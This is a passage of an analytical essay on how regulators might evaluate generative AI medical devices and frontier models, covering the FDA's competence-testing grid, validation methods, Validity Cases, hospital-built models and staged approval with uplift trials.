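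The higher a device's position on the grid, the more evidence its maker would need. But the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing device classes, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington warned that formal policy could take months or years.

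Nobody can test every question that a patient might ask a chatbot. The FDA pointed out that medical boards don't test doctors on every case they might meet either, and suggested assessing a device's competence in a similar way. The maker would first run the finished product through benchmarks, large sets of standard tests covering skills such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions and calculating doses. Refusing too many reasonable requests would count as a failure.

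The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using one or more of these methods:

| Method | What happens | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device responds to material from past patients | Performance |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its output does not affect anyone's care | Performance |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | Performance |
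| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how well the device handled real cases | Performance |
| Prospective study | The device takes part in the care of new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Outcome-based if researchers compare what happens to patients with and without it |

A competence test is performance evidence unless the maker conducts a comparative study of patients, and the FDA said that not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment cannot measure a device's effect on patients because it keeps the device from influencing their care.

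The comparison with doctors is too reassuring. Examiners test a sample of a medical student's knowledge and infer the rest. That works reasonably well because people who can diagnose a textbook case can usually also question a frightened patient, and because new doctors spend years under supervision. Chatbots' abilities aren't linked in the same way. In the Oxford-led study, chatbots sometimes did far better on exam questions than their users did on matching cases. A fault in a popular chatbot can also affect everyone who uses it, which is many more people than one doctor treats.

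The FDA's answer is to test the finished product in realistic conversations as well as on exam questions. This could catch the problem the Oxford researchers found, but trained actors playing patients may describe symptoms more completely than real patients do. Makers could recruit untrained volunteers instead, as the Oxford researchers did.

For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA is considering comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". That would be a sensible standard for a device that replaces an ordinary consultation. It would be too low if the patient would otherwise see a specialist, and perhaps too high if the patient would otherwise see nobody.

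The FDA also asked whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which helps companies get such devices through FDA review, strongly favours the idea. It argues that a study before release tests one version at one point in time and can bankrupt a company before its first sale, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

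Innolitics is right about unpredictable failures, but the exchange lacks an important feature of accelerated approval. A drug company that starts with a surrogate endpoint must later give the regulator stronger evidence. Repeated benchmarks and reviews of conversations would only give the FDA more performance evidence. A chatbot could give accurate advice for years and pass every check without affecting anyone's health. The exchange would be much better if it included a comparative trial with a deadline.

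*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that FDA guidance already lets evidence collected after release fill some gaps in other device applications, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. The FDA has gone further in its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes pilot. Companies in the pilot can sell their products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. As with other surveillance, however, the pilot's data cannot show a benefit without a comparison group.

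### Responses to the FDA's ideas

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supported the two axes as a concept but objected to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It wanted the FDA to test the particular tasks a device performs and record where the device is unreliable. This is a good criticism, because a patient who hears that a chatbot passed the same sort of test as a doctor may trust it with problems outside its intended use.

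The Chamber also worried about sharp boundaries on the grid. If a slight change of wording moves a device from giving information to directing action and doubles the evidence required, companies will focus on the wording. The Chamber asked for clear criteria and worked examples. It opposed treating a device as riskier just because patients use it, since some such devices only provide information for a later appointment. That is reasonable for those devices, but many patients will act on what a chatbot tells them before they see a clinician.

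Lenz thought that benchmarks and clinical confirmation were essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. The more basic gap she identified was that the FDA had not discussed how a maker should specify what a generative device is supposed to do. Without a specification, the maker has no principled way to set a pass mark. Aviation had a similar weakness, in that wrong requirements caused most software failures there.

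Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a federal licence for a machine that practises medicine could make it unclear whether the federal government is regulating a product or a profession.

Nobody has settled who would pay for such schemes. Makers would presumably fund the tests before release, perhaps using benchmarks that independent bodies maintain. The FDA asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers may resist doing most of it. In earlier comments to the FDA on monitoring AI, the trade group AdvaMed opposed new "duplicative or prescriptive"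 requirements and preferred to build on existing quality systems, MedTech Dive reported.

The FDA has not decided what would trigger a withdrawal either. An obvious rule would be to suspend a device that falls below the scores it needed for authorisation. Regulators who accept less proof before release need to set that rule in advance, because hospitals may depend on the device by the time a problem appears, as they did on Epic's sepsis model.

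### Models that hospitals build for themselves

In 2026 Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use but do not sell. Gottlieb thought these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

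An academic centre is well placed to produce outcome-based evidence because it has its patients' later records, employs people who know how to run trials, and can switch off its own software immediately. Suppose a centre admits 20,000 patients a year and 10% of them return as emergencies within a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, it would need to randomly assign about 27,000 new admissions, which would take about 16 months.

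The main weakness of lighter rules for a hospital's own model is that the same institution would build, use and judge it. Researchers whose careers depend on a model may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work. A finding that the model works might also not apply elsewhere, since Epic's sepsis model performed differently from one hospital to another. The lighter rules should therefore stop applying when another hospital wants to use the model.

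Congress would have to decide who pays and when a centre must stop using the model. The centre could reasonably pay, since it would avoid the cost of a commercial application. An outside body could approve the stopping rule before doctors start using the model. For example, the rule could require the centre to switch the model off if more patients return as emergencies in the group treated with its help than in the group treated without it.

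### A separate case for each use

Mukundan and colleagues propose approving claims instead of products. Before an institution relies on an AI system for a decision that seriously affects people, it would write a Validity Case explaining exactly what it is claiming and why the evidence supports that claim. A Validity Case is structured like a safety case for a frontier model, but its conclusion is that an output means what the institution says it means, rather than that a system is acceptably safe.

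Their main example is an employer that wants to reject job applicants automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. The model's predictions have been accurate for past employees, and managers interpret a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer relies on three claims: that the model can predict how long applicants will stay, that the score indicates something about their character, and that rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment.

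The evidence does not fully support any of them. The model's record covers only people the company hired, so it may not hold for all applicants. People also leave jobs because of bad managers or long commutes, which have nothing to do with diligence. Even perfect predictions would not show that the company ends up with better staff. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence and would not allow automatic rejection until the employer had better evidence for the other two claims.

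An assessor can reach four conclusions:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or not rely on the system.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may use the system for that purpose only.
- If new evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider the decisions it has already made.

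The last rule sets the trigger for withdrawal. Withdrawal goes further than a product recall because the employer might have to reassess people it rejected months earlier. The institution must also name in advance who can suspend the system and which changes, such as a new model or a different group of patients, require a fresh assessment.

Even a successful trial would support only a limited claim. If a trial shows that doctors finish their paperwork sooner when AI summarises patients' records, the hospital could claim that the software saves time, but not that the summaries are safe. A summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" takes no longer to read, but could lead a doctor to avoid the best treatment.

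The institutions that sell and use the system, and so benefit from it, would pay for the evidence. The supplier would provide evidence of what the system can do, and the hospital or employer would have to show that this evidence applies to its own patients or applicants. A small clinic may not be able to afford a local study, but suppliers could reduce the expense by sharing evidence among similar clinics.

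Mukundan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has yet tested whether their method leads to better decisions, or whether different assessors using it would agree. Disagreement seems likely, because the method sets no universal threshold for how strong the evidence must be. The calculation with 200 tools could help, because if assessors had to write down the pass rates they assumed, others could at least see which ones they disagreed with.

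### Adapting the schemes to frontier models

The FDA would apply its competence tests to each finished medical product built on a frontier model, not to the underlying model, so a single model might go through the process dozens of times. To reduce the repetition, the FDA suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would confidentially describe its design, training data and known failures in health care. Companies could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA recognised that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

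The two-axis grid would not work for misuse because it measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer, whereas correct answers make someone trying to build a biological weapon more dangerous. A Validity Case has a different gap because it relies on the user to write it. A bank could write one before using a frontier model to assess loans, but someone using the same model to defraud pensioners would not.

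An AI company could do something roughly similar to Gottlieb's idea by using its own unreleased model internally, where it could study the effects closely and stop quickly. But a hospital's model mainly puts that hospital's patients at risk, while an AI company's unreleased model could harm people everywhere if someone stole it.

Staged approval is the most adaptable of these schemes. A developer could start with capability tests, then release the model only to vetted organisations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 under government pressure. During that stage, independent researchers could run an uplift trial at the developer's expense. The regulator would set a limit on the increase in danger before the trial, and allow general release if the trial ruled out an increase above that limit.

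This would work only while the model stayed on the developer's computers. Ordinary penalties would also be weak if the regulator allowed general release before the trial was complete. Makena was worth selling for 12 years, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so a developer could ignore the trial and lose little when the approval ended. The regulator could solve this by refusing to consider the developer's next model until it had completed the trial of the last one.

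Bayes' theorem also applies to tests for dangerous models, where the regulator cares most about the chance that a model that passes is still dangerous. Suppose 2% of new frontier models could give criminals serious help with a biological weapon, and capability tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. About one in 220 of the models that pass would still be dangerous. That risk might be acceptable for a model that its developer can withdraw, but far too high for one whose weights anyone can download. A regulator would have the most trouble checking the 80% figure, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous.
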